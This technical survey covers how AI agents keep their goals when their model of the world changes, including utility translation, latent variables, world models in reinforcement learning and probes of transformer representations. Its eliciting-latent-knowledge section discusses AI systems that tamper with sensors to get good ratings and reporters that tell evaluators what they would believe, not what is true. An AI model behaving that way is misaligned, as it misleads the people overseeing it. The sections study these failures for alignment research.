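In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc searched for φ and ψ by making small improvements from random starting points, which led to several different local optima. The best of ten runs gave this translation, shown here with a second goal for comparison:

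| New square | Old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation is imperfect for the middle squares. When the agent moves right from new square 3, φ places it on old square 2 or 3 with about equal probability, and the move takes it to old square 3 or 4. De Blanc's ψ maps old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715, so the translated prediction gives new square 4 a probability of 0.503 × 0.715, or 0.36. In the new model the agent is certain to arrive there, so this step adds about 1.5 bits to the total error. The original goal still carries over because the right end has its own sensor reading in both models.

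The method goes wrong when the goal concerns something the sensor never shows. As finite-state models, programs N, S and O from the two-lamp room each have two states, one with lamp A on and one with it off. Their matrices are identical, and de Blanc requires φ to depend only on the models' structure, not on their state labels. φ therefore matches "A on, B on" in S with "A on, B off" in O, with zero error.

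De Blanc suggests that a programmer could write a utility function for one model and have it translated to all the others before switching the agent on. If the programmer writes "1 if lamp B is lit" for program S, the translation turns this goal about the hidden lamp into a goal about the visible one. The translated function gives 1 under O when B is dark and under N when there is no lamp B.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also assumes that the two models have nearly the same structure because both describe the same reality. This assumption is reasonable for corridors of four and five squares, but much less so for atoms and quantum fields.

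### Utility attached to events

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski rejects "reductive utility", the idea that utility has to be a function of basic physical states. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration, and a computable function assigns each world a number. An agent that values beauty then needs a beauty detector that works on quarks, and a new one if quarks turn out not to be basic.

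Demski prefers a framework developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns probabilities and desirabilities directly to events, such as "this stone is a diamond". There need not be any complete worlds, and events about tables have the same standing as events about quarks. If X and Y cannot both happen, their desirabilities must satisfy

U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

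An agent that learns nuclear physics can keep the event "this stone is a diamond" and divide it into more specific events. Suppose the event has a desirability of 10, and the agent learns that 1 percent of its probability comes from diamonds made of carbon-14. The agent can value both kinds at 10, or value carbon-14 diamonds at 0 and the others at 10.1, since 0.99 × 10.1 is about 10. It keeps its original goal either way, but averaging doesn't determine how much it should value carbon-14 diamonds. The agent also needs beliefs that connect "diamond" with arrangements of nuclei, so part of the translation problem moves from its utilities to its probabilities.

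A reviewer of Demski's essay agrees that the ontology problem is real but objects that the framework only hints at a solution. Someone still has to specify the language in which the agent states events and how observations change their desirability, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves well. The reviewer adds that infra-Bayesian physicalism handles changes of ontology while keeping a utility function, but that it requires accepting the monotonicity principle.

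Demski also argues that preferences over events can include some that no computable function of worlds can express. Suppose a button is worth 10 if the agent ever pushes it and −10 if it never does. A program that searches an endless history for the push would never finish if there was none, but an agent can still assign a probability to an eventual push and revise it each day. The reviewer answers with a case where the day of the push depends on when a random program halts, which makes even the probability of a push uncomputable.

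Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, defended the Jeffrey–Bolker framework for agents that are part of the world they reason about. They want an agent to be able to represent every proposition it can entertain, including ones about itself, without having to consider events it thinks impossible. These requirements are good reasons to prefer events to worlds, but neither determines how much an agent should value something it has only just learned to describe.

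### Values defined on latent variables

Unlike de Blanc's agent, which translates its own goals, an AI that serves a person has to translate that person's goals. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that this is hard because human values depend on latent states in human models of the world. People care about trees and other people's happiness, which they infer from their senses, and they also care whether these things are really as they seem.

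Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from possible futures and asks for a ranking. The person ranks pictures of mass graves low but can't account for killings that the pictures don't show. The AI may then learn to prefer futures where mass killings stay out of the news. To avoid this, it has to optimise the variable in the person's model of the world, such as how many people are killed, rather than the person's estimate of it. But the variable may correspond to nothing real, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy. The AI's predictions may be wrong if it uses the human model, but the variables that the person's values depend on may be undefined in a better one.

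One reviewer sees this as largely de Blanc's problem in a new setting, and thinks Wentworth overlooks that people keep learning, so their models are never fixed. The reviewer proposes a loose model that contains the variables the person values but leaves open the laws connecting them. Every hypothesis must then refine this model and include a map from its states back to the loose model's states. If the loose model included lamp B, S and O would each have to specify the states in which B is lit, which prevents de Blanc's mix-up. But the loose model can never change, and the map is the kind of bridge rule that Kosoy and Appel wanted to avoid.

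Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, found conditions under which one agent's variable is certain to exist in another's model. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each uses latent variables that, once known, make X₁ and X₂ independent. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latents he uses, if and only if she can also work it out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

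If each observation determines Alice's latent, Bob's latents must determine it too, because they contain all the information the observations share. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice has no guarantee that his latents determine hers unless each observation does. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature meets the conditions because any two separated portions determine the same temperature and are otherwise nearly independent. The result also holds approximately, with a bound on the error.

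Being a diamond might qualify, since separate chips of a stone each show what it is made of. Lamp B being lit does not, because an agent that is unsure whether S or O is true cannot tell from any reading whether B is lit. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for things that leave no trace, and de Blanc's method also failed for them.

In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of this research, Wentworth writes that natural latents identify which information matters at a distance but give less guidance on how a mind should represent it. A commenter there objects that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the architecture of human minds, in which case an AI would have no reason to form them. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises the work for having too few worked examples and for tying its mathematics to them too loosely. The theorem is sound, but no one knows whether it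 covers much of what people value.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even when an AI's model includes the fact a person cares about, the person still has to extract it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with the SmartVault, a building full of cameras and machinery that guards a diamond. Given a plan for the machinery, a trained predictor predicts the video that the cameras would record. People choose plans whose videos look good, but in some of those plans the machinery replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the cameras. To predict the video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering internally.

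The natural remedy is to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on scenes they understand. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video.

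The direct translator and the human simulator are two reporters that agree on every scene that people judge correctly, and disagree when tampering fools people. Labelling mistakes in the training data favour the wrong reporter, the human simulator. If people mislabel 3 scenes out of 1,000, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 997.

Christiano and colleagues tried to fix this with better training data. One idea was to have a person run the vault and try to fool other people, but a reporter could do well in training by reasoning as well as possible within human concepts. Another was to use AI assistants to speed up human science, but training a network might still be a more efficient way to discover things. They then imagined people adopting whatever model predicts best. That model might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond, in which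 case the people labelling the data would face their own ontological crisis.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. They define an honest answer as the most probable one according to the agent's own model. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. Even if the evaluator is always right in training, training may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere and the training method has no preference among agents that perform equally well.

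The proof assumes that people and the agent share one set of variables, so the difficulty exists even without a change of ontology. The proof doesn't rule out training methods that favour honest agents on other grounds, such as by examining their internal states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes another attempt, in which developers train a language model under oversight of varying quality, tell it the quality each time, and then ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. They hope the model will extrapolate beyond all the evaluators used in training, but it might instead extrapolate to a person who is merely harder to fool.

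A predictor has to represent the tampering because the tampering explains the video. Lamp B doesn't explain any reading, so a predictor may have no knowledge of the lamp to elicit.

### The stability of history-based utility

A history-based utility function avoids these problems because actions and sensor readings stay the same under every theory of physics. Kosoy and Appel seek similar stability by defining value over the outputs of computations. De Blanc mentions AIXI as an agent that can never have an ontological crisis, but finds its solution unsatisfactory because a reward is only a proxy for the changes that designers want. For example, an agent that maximises pictures of diamonds will keep pursuing pictures rather than diamonds, whether it believes in atoms or quantum fields.

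The stability is more useful when the readings include people's ratings. If physicists discover a new isotope, the people who rate the agent can decide whether it counts, and the utility function stays the same. This leaves the rebinding to the people best placed to do it, but it works only while they can tell what the agent has done. In the SmartVault they can't, so they would give a fake a high rating.

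A designer could instead replace the world-based utility function with the history-based one, but would have to calculate it from the hypotheses available at the time. If someone later finds a better theory of what is behind the wall, the agent's predictions can improve, but its utility function will still contain the old guess about lamp B.

Defining utility over a record of actions and readings does not work for every change either. De Blanc assumes fixed sets of actions and readings, and leaves open what to do when someone replaces the agent's sensors. If an engineer swaps the one-bit sensor for a camera, a utility function that counts 1s cannot be applied until someone decides which pictures correspond to a 1.

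## Choosing a world model in reinforcement learning: observations or latent states

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many agents also learn a world model, a program that predicts the results of each action, so they can test plans before acting. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) divides these programs into models that predict observations and models that predict latent states. Designers choose between them mostly based on speed and accuracy. This choice only loosely resembles the one between phenomenalist and physicalist hypotheses, because a latent state need not represent anything in the world.

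### Hidden states or predictions

The standard model with hidden states is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of hidden states, a set of actions, a set of observations and three kinds of probability: T(j | i, a) for moving from state i to state j after action a, O(o | i, a) for observing o when the agent takes action a in state i, and the probability of starting in each state. The agent never observes the hidden state, so it keeps a belief state b, which assigns a probability to each one. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state:

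b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) × O(o | i, a) × T(j | i, a) / P(o | b, a)

In 2001, Littman, Sutton and Singh, in *Predictive Representations of State*, proposed a model that does without hidden states. They define a test as a sequence of future actions and observations, such as "switch on, read 1, switch on, read 1". The prediction for a test is the probability that those observations occur if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation, or PSR, is a list of predictions for a few core tests, chosen so that the agent can calculate the prediction for any other test from them. In the linear version, the calculation is a weighted sum:

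p(t | h) = Σᵢ mᵢ(t) × p(qᵢ | h)

Here h is the history so far, the qᵢ are the core tests, and the weights mᵢ(t) are the same for every history. The agent's state is therefore a set of predictions of what it will observe, and it doesn't represent anything that might produce those observations.

A PSR can keep information that a fixed window of recent observations would lose. In one of Littman and colleagues' examples, an agent moves along a row of five squares. "Float" moves it one square left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right end. It observes 1 if it resets while already at the right end, and 0 otherwise. The probability that a reset produces a 1 is 1 straight after another reset, 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling towards 0.2 with more floats. A model that uses only the last ten turns makes the same prediction after ten floats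 as after twenty. A linear PSR can model the example correctly with five tests, the same as the number of squares, and two tests are enough if the update rule can be nonlinear.

### The system-dynamics matrix

*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) compares the two kinds of model using an infinite table called the system-dynamics matrix. It has a row for every possible history and a column for every possible test, and each entry is the probability that the test succeeds after that history. The rank of the matrix is the smallest number of columns whose weighted sums can produce all the others, so it is the number of core tests a linear PSR needs.

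If a POMDP with k hidden states describes the system, the rank is at most k. To predict a test, the POMDP averages over its hidden states:

p(t | h) = Σᵢ b_h(i) × uᵢ(t)

Here b_h is the belief state after history h, and uᵢ(t) is the chance that test t succeeds from hidden state i. Every row of the matrix is therefore a mixture of the same k rows, u₁ to u_k, so the matrix has rank at most k. This means a linear PSR never needs more tests than a POMDP needs states. But a POMDP can need more states than a linear PSR needs tests. Singh and colleagues cite a system of rank 3 that no finite POMDP can describe, which is possible because the weights in a PSR, unlike probabilities, can be negative.

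Now suppose that lamp A lights when the switch is on and its bulb works, and that a working bulb has a 0.1 chance of burning out after each turn. Lamp B is behind the wall, either lit or dark, and never affects the sensor. A POMDP of this room has four hidden states:

| Hidden state | On, read 1 | On, read 0 | On, read 1, on, read 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb works, B lit | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Bulb works, B dark | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
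| Bulb dead, B lit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bulb dead, B dark | 0 | 1 | 0 |

There are four rows but only two distinct ones, so the rank is 2. The tests "on, read 1" and "on, read 0" can serve as the core tests. If the agent starts out certain that the bulb works and leaves the switch off for one turn, the predictions for these tests become 0.9 and 0.1. The prediction for two readings of 1 in a row is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.81. With ten lamps behind the wall, the POMDP would have 2,048 hidden states, but the rank would still be 2.

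A POMDP agent can assign a probability of 0.8 to lamp B being lit, but the PSR contains no number for lamp B. *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (2014) measures a system's complexity by the rank. Adding lamp B does not make the room more complex by that measure, although adding it to a program makes the program longer.

### Sutton's case for checkable knowledge

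Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has long argued for building knowledge out of predictions about experience. In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) says that an AI system can maintain only the knowledge it can check for itself. Programmers can put "birds have wings" into a database, but if the system cannot test the claim, people have to find and correct every mistake. In a note from the same week, Sutton (2001) describes a robot that has only a visual chair detector and so depends on people to say which objects are chairs. If the robot also has a routine for trying to sit, it can check whether it succeeded and improve the detector on its own.

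In *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton classes a POMDP's belief state as "objective" because its probabilities concern states of the external world. He prefers an "experiential" state, a summary of past experience that helps predict and control future experience, and counts PSRs as one example. He argues that agents get information only through their sensors and affect the world only through their actions, so everything they know about the world is a fact about their experience.

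The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises concern where an agent's evidence comes from, not what its knowledge is about. A cook may have only a thermometer to go by, but "the oven is at 200 degrees" is still a claim about the oven. Sutton's practical point still holds, because an agent can correct a belief by itself only if the belief has consequences the agent can observe.

General value functions are meant to bridge the large gap between a claim like "the Eiffel tower is in Paris" and a prediction like "the 7th pixel will be blue in 3 steps". They predict how much of a chosen signal will accumulate if the agent behaves in a certain way. In *Representing Knowledge as Predictions*, Ring (2021) works through a thought experiment in which an agent stacks such predictions in layers. For example, a robot might predict whether it would feel a bump if it rolled forward, and then predict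 how that prediction would change if it turned left.

Chisholm's objection to phenomenalism applies here too, since a robot with a broken leg will fail to sit on a good chair. But Sutton needs only tests that catch enough mistakes, such as trying to sit, so "this is a chair" doesn't have to mean the same as any list of predictions. No such test exists for Lamp B, so by Sutton's standard the agent could never maintain a belief about it.

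The same argument shapes Sutton's recent work on world models. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want agents to learn a model that predicts the consequences of their actions, such as how a user's heart rate will change after a recommendation to join a gym, and to correct it whenever a prediction fails. They also want rewards to come from measurements, such as carbon dioxide levels for an agent working on global warming. Such a reward is still history-based, and an agent could raise it by tampering with the instruments. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed argues that agents should learn from simulators they build themselves, because they can then fix errors in them without waiting for an engineer to notice.

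So Sutton objects to variables whose meaning people fix from outside, not to internal variables in general. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk on his proposed agent design, calls for world models, planning and abstractions that the agent continually creates. The design is still mostly a plan. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said he had no large-scale example to show because researchers still lack reliable methods for continual learning.

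### Why designers use latent states

A camera image contains many numbers, most of which describe textures, shadows and background. A latent state can be much smaller. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports the view that predicting in an abstract space may use a model's capacity better than reconstructing every detail of a scene.

Latent states also help with transfer and planning. V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model, learned its latent states from over a million hours of internet video. *RoboJEPA* (2026) reports that the model's developers then trained a predictor for it on a small amount of robot data, after which V-JEPA 2 could plan how a robot arm should handle objects without training on the particular task. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) puts its planning time at about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a similar planner that generates pixels. Sixteen seconds is still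 slow for a robot, and *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) attributes the delay to the search over action sequences that the system has to repeat each time it acts.

To provide these advantages, the latent state must keep the information the task needs, but it need not describe the world correctly. What it keeps depends on the training target.

### Three training targets

Designers usually can't score a latent state directly, because they have no correct value to compare it with. Instead, they score predictions that the state helps to make.

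Agents in the Dreamer line learn a world model that compresses observations into latent states, from which a decoder can reconstruct the observations. They then practise on sequences generated by the model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduces Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded play. It did substantially better than VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, with a hundredth of the data, and also beat agents that only imitated the recordings. Training a model to reconstruct observations tends to make it represent anything visible, whether or not it matters to the task.

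The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, searches for moves inside a model trained to predict rewards, the value of positions and good moves. Training does not reward the model's hidden state for matching the board.

The theory behind this is value equivalence, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces to work by Grimm and colleagues in 2020. Fix a set of policies and a set of value functions, which assign a number to each state. Leaving rewards aside, a model P̃ is value equivalent to the true dynamics P if, for every action a that those policies take in a state s and every value function v in the set,

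Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) × v(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)

Suppose that turning on a switch makes a lamp either bright or dark, with equal probability, and that a bright lamp is worth 1, a dim one 0.5 and a dark one 0. A model that always predicts a dim lamp gives the correct expected value of 0.5, although the lamp is never dim. If the designer adds a second value function that assigns 1 to a bright lamp and 0 to a dim or dark one, the true expected value is still 0.5 but the model gives 0, so it is no longer value equivalent. Adding policies and value functions rules out more models until only the true dynamics remain. With a single task, though, a value-equivalent model can be wrong even about what the agent will see.

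*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) finds a further problem when the model involves chance. A family of training losses that includes MuZero's is uncalibrated for such models, meaning that minimising the loss need not produce the correct model. In the lamp example, suppose the loss is the squared difference between the value of a state drawn from the model and the value of the state that actually occurs. The model that always predicts "dim" has a loss of 0.25 every time, while the correct model, which predicts "bright" or "dark" at random, is wrong half the time and has an average loss of 0.5.

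Joint-embedding models predict neither pixels nor rewards. They predict the latent state that the model's own encoder will compute from the next observation. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the training loss of one recent version:

L = average of ‖P(E(oₖ), g(aₖ)) − E(oₖ₊₁)‖² + λR(E)

The encoder E turns an observation into a latent state, g encodes the action, and P predicts the next latent state. Without the last term, an encoder that gave every observation the same latent state would have no error. The regulariser R penalises this collapse, and λ sets how strongly.

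The system plans by looking for actions whose predicted latent state is close to that of a goal, often a picture of the desired result. The goal is therefore still an observation, and a convincing fake of the scene would satisfy it. The system also handles chance poorly, because a predictor that gives a single answer tends towards the average of the possible outcomes. *From Generation to Simulation* describes a variational version that predicts probabilities instead, but its developers have tested it only in theory and on toy problems.

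Developers have started to build larger joint-embedding models. *RoboJEPA* describes models of up to 8 billion parameters and a dataset of about 2.87 million recorded movements from 12 robot platforms. It keeps V-JEPA's encoder fixed and studies how the predictor improves with scale.

### What training cannot settle about a latent state

Observations determine a model's latent states only up to observational equivalence. Let f be a reversible recoding of the latent states in any model that uses them to predict observations. If the encoder produces f(z) instead of z, and the rest of the model undoes the recoding before using the state, every prediction stays the same. A score based on predictions therefore gives both versions the same result. Swapping the labels "B lit" and "B dark" in the POMDP of the room is a recoding of this kind. Merging the two states, as the PSR does, also preserves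 every prediction.

Extra assumptions can narrow the choice. *GURU* (2026) cites a proof by Klindt and colleagues that a joint-embedding model with a certain regulariser recovers a system's latent variables if the system's dynamics stay the same over time and its noise is additive. Klindt and colleagues also worked out where the guarantee fails. The result is valuable for variables that affect the data, such as the position of a robot's arm. It could not extend to lamp B, because the encoder receives only the observation, which is the same whether B is lit or dark.

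A latent variable therefore doesn't by itself make a model physicalist, just as variable B didn't in program S. An ordinary POMDP takes the agent's actions as external input, as AIXI's environment programs do, so it can describe both lamps and still leave out the computer that chooses the actions.

### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

Some agents learn which actions work without an explicit world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent must still contain a world model if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals.

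They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent observes the full state, has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, or choices between such sequences, and the depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the probability of the best possible agent. Someone who can query the agent with goals and watch its choices can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

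√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a switch lights a lamp with probability 0.7, and an experimenter wants to learn this number from the agent's choices. The agent can succeed in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the lamp light at most k times in ten tries, or press a blue button and then have it light more than k times. When k is 6, a perfect agent presses blue, because the lamp lights more than six times with probability 0.65. When k is 7, it presses red, because the lamp lights at most seven times with probability 0.62. From the change at 7, the experimenter can infer that the probability is about 0.7.

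For an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound on the error for this transition is 0.068 at depth 101 and 0.022 at depth 1,001. The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If a transition has probability 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only has to achieve immediate results need not contain any model, since its choices can reveal nothing about the probabilities.

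A simplified version of the method was tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent plans with one. An agent that looked up the right action for each goal in a huge table would also satisfy the theorem. The method needs only the agent's behaviour, whereas probing experiments examine a network's internal activations.

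The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state, so it does not cover hidden objects such as lamp B behind the wall, which are where phenomenalists and physicalists differ. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about latent variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to hidden states and to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. The result holds even if every state produces the same observation.

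Cifuentes explains that the agent needs knowledge of the hidden world because its goals still refer to the real states, so it can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. In the proof, moving at random after the first action is good enough, and the only real decision is which half of the either-or goal to attempt. An agent that made this decision well for goals about lamp B would have to contain the probability that B lights up. It could not have learned that probability from its observations, so a designer would have to supply it, or the agent would need a lucky prior. If the goals refer only to observations, Cifuentes notes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden world, and which parts of it such an agent must still know is an open question.

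## Testing whether a trained predictor has learned the state behind its data

Designers choose the form of a model's latent states, but they have to test the trained model to find out what information those states contain. They can try to read the true state from the network's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute while processing an input. They can also change the activations and see how the output changes, or give the network new tasks that a correct model of the state would make easy. All three tests require knowing the true state already, so most experiments use board games, street maps or simulated planets.

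### Decoding the state from activations

To decode a state, a tester trains a probe, a small model that predicts the state from a network's activations. The tester collects the activations from many inputs, labels each set with the correct state, trains the probe on some of them and scores it on the rest.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied this method to Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 20 million random games written as lists of squares. The training data included no boards or rules. On new games, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still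 only 0.02 percent when the training data left out every game that began with one particular move of the four possible.

Their best probe misjudged whether a square was black, white or empty only 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20 percent of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced this failure to the labels. The network predicts moves for both players, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. With those labels, a linear probe was 99.6 percent accurate. So a probe can fail just because its labels don't match how the network represents the state. Yuan and Søgaard (2025),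 in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later found the board layout in seven language models trained on the game.

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly. When observations leave the state uncertain, the best predictor tracks a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible states, as a POMDP agent does. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in transformers trained on artificial sequences. One of their examples repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit forever. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random bit is next. Someone who sees 10 can't tell whether the next symbol is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both observers give a probability of 1/2 that the next symbol is 0, but the first is certain that the symbol after that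 will be 0, while the second gives that a probability of 1/4.

A network trained to predict only the next symbol can still represent differences between belief states that imply the same next-symbol probabilities. Shai and colleagues tested this on a process with 36 distinct belief states, many of which share those probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-symbol probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. The researchers had to combine activations from every layer to see this, and a probe on the final layer alone would have missed it.

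*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same structure in ordinary language models. The researchers gave six open models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 artificial processes, most of them newly designed. The models had not been trained on these processes, so they had to infer the pattern from the sequence itself. Linear probes of the models' activations recovered the belief states with peak R² values of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers shuffled the belief states so that they no longer matched the activations, the probes recovered almost nothing.

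### When a probe succeeds for the wrong reason

A probe can also succeed without the network having a model of the world. Earlier researchers had decoded the coordinates of cities from language models and taken this as evidence of an internal map. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. These embeddings involve no reasoning about geography, but probes on them still predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, because places in one country share vocabulary, which is enough to put them roughly in the right part of the world. The language model Llama-2 reached about 0.9, but fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which don't confuse places that share a name, did as well as another language model, Pythia-2.8B.

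A probe can score perfectly even if the predictor has not learned the state being tested. In the two-lamp room, suppose program S is true, so lamp B always matches lamp A, and a tester who can see behind the wall trains a probe to decode B. The probe will be right every time, because it can decode A and report the result as B. In a room where O is true, the predictor's inputs and activations stay the same, so the probe gives the same answers and is wrong every time. A tester therefore needs cases in which the usual relation between the state and whatever accompanies it does not hold.

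Even a state that the network represents may have little effect on its output. The models that Balcells and colleagues tested typically predicted no better than a rule based only on the last few symbols. For most of the processes, a separate readout trained on the activations predicted better than the model's own output, so the activations contained information that the output did not fully reflect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates a network's activations into features and compares those a probe relies on with those that affect the network's behaviour. Removing features that belonged to both groups changed the output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used.

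### Changing the state and watching the output

A tester can find out whether a network uses a state by editing the network's representation of it. Li and colleagues took a position partway through an Othello game and adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output showed that one square had changed. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the average was 0.06. The network could not have learned the right moves for those boards by remembering similar games.

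Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer. They also found that the board representation did not fully explain the network's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board could first be decoded. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. But editing the board representation in these late positions also changed the predicted moves, which suggests that the network uses more than one method at once.

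Balcells and colleagues also edited the activations of language models. Replacing the part that carried the belief state with a suitable substitute left the predictions about as good as before, but substituting an unrelated belief state made them much worse. This is good evidence that the models use belief states on artificial sequences. The evidence for ordinary text is weaker, because nobody knows the true hidden states behind a newspaper article. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search of a pretrained language model for clusters of features with the right shape. The search found one that passed both a prediction test and an editing test.

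An edit to a network's activations that has no effect, or a strange one, doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the state. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, had the language model Llama-3.2 infer the parameters of a normal distribution from samples. Its representations of these parameters lay along curved surfaces, so pushing the activations in a straight line took them off the surface and changed things the tester meant to leave alone. Edits that followed the curve avoided this. Testers should also make random edits of the same size for comparison, since any large enough change will affect the output somehow.

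### Checking how the system generalises

Decoding and editing both require access to the network's activations. A tester without that access can still check whether the network behaves as if it had a correct model of the state.

Counting valid predictions is a poor way to test whether a predictor has learned the state behind its data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but more than 99 percent of its moves are legal because the column still has room.

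Vafa and colleagues proposed two better tests. If two sequences lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, the network should allow some continuation after only one of them. They applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each route started with its origin and destination. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes with random variations in street length, and a third from random walks.

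| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection decoded by a probe | Same place, same continuations | Different places told apart | Valid routes when 10% of turns are forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Shortest, with variations | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(The detours forced each network to take the legal turn it considered least likely. The legal-turn scores are rounded up.)

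The first network found the true shortest path 97 percent of the time, but it nearly always failed once detours took it off that path. The network trained on random walks did far better, but only about half its routes were valid when three-quarters of its turns were forced. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that its routes implied. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They concluded that even this network was very far from recovering the map of Manhattan.

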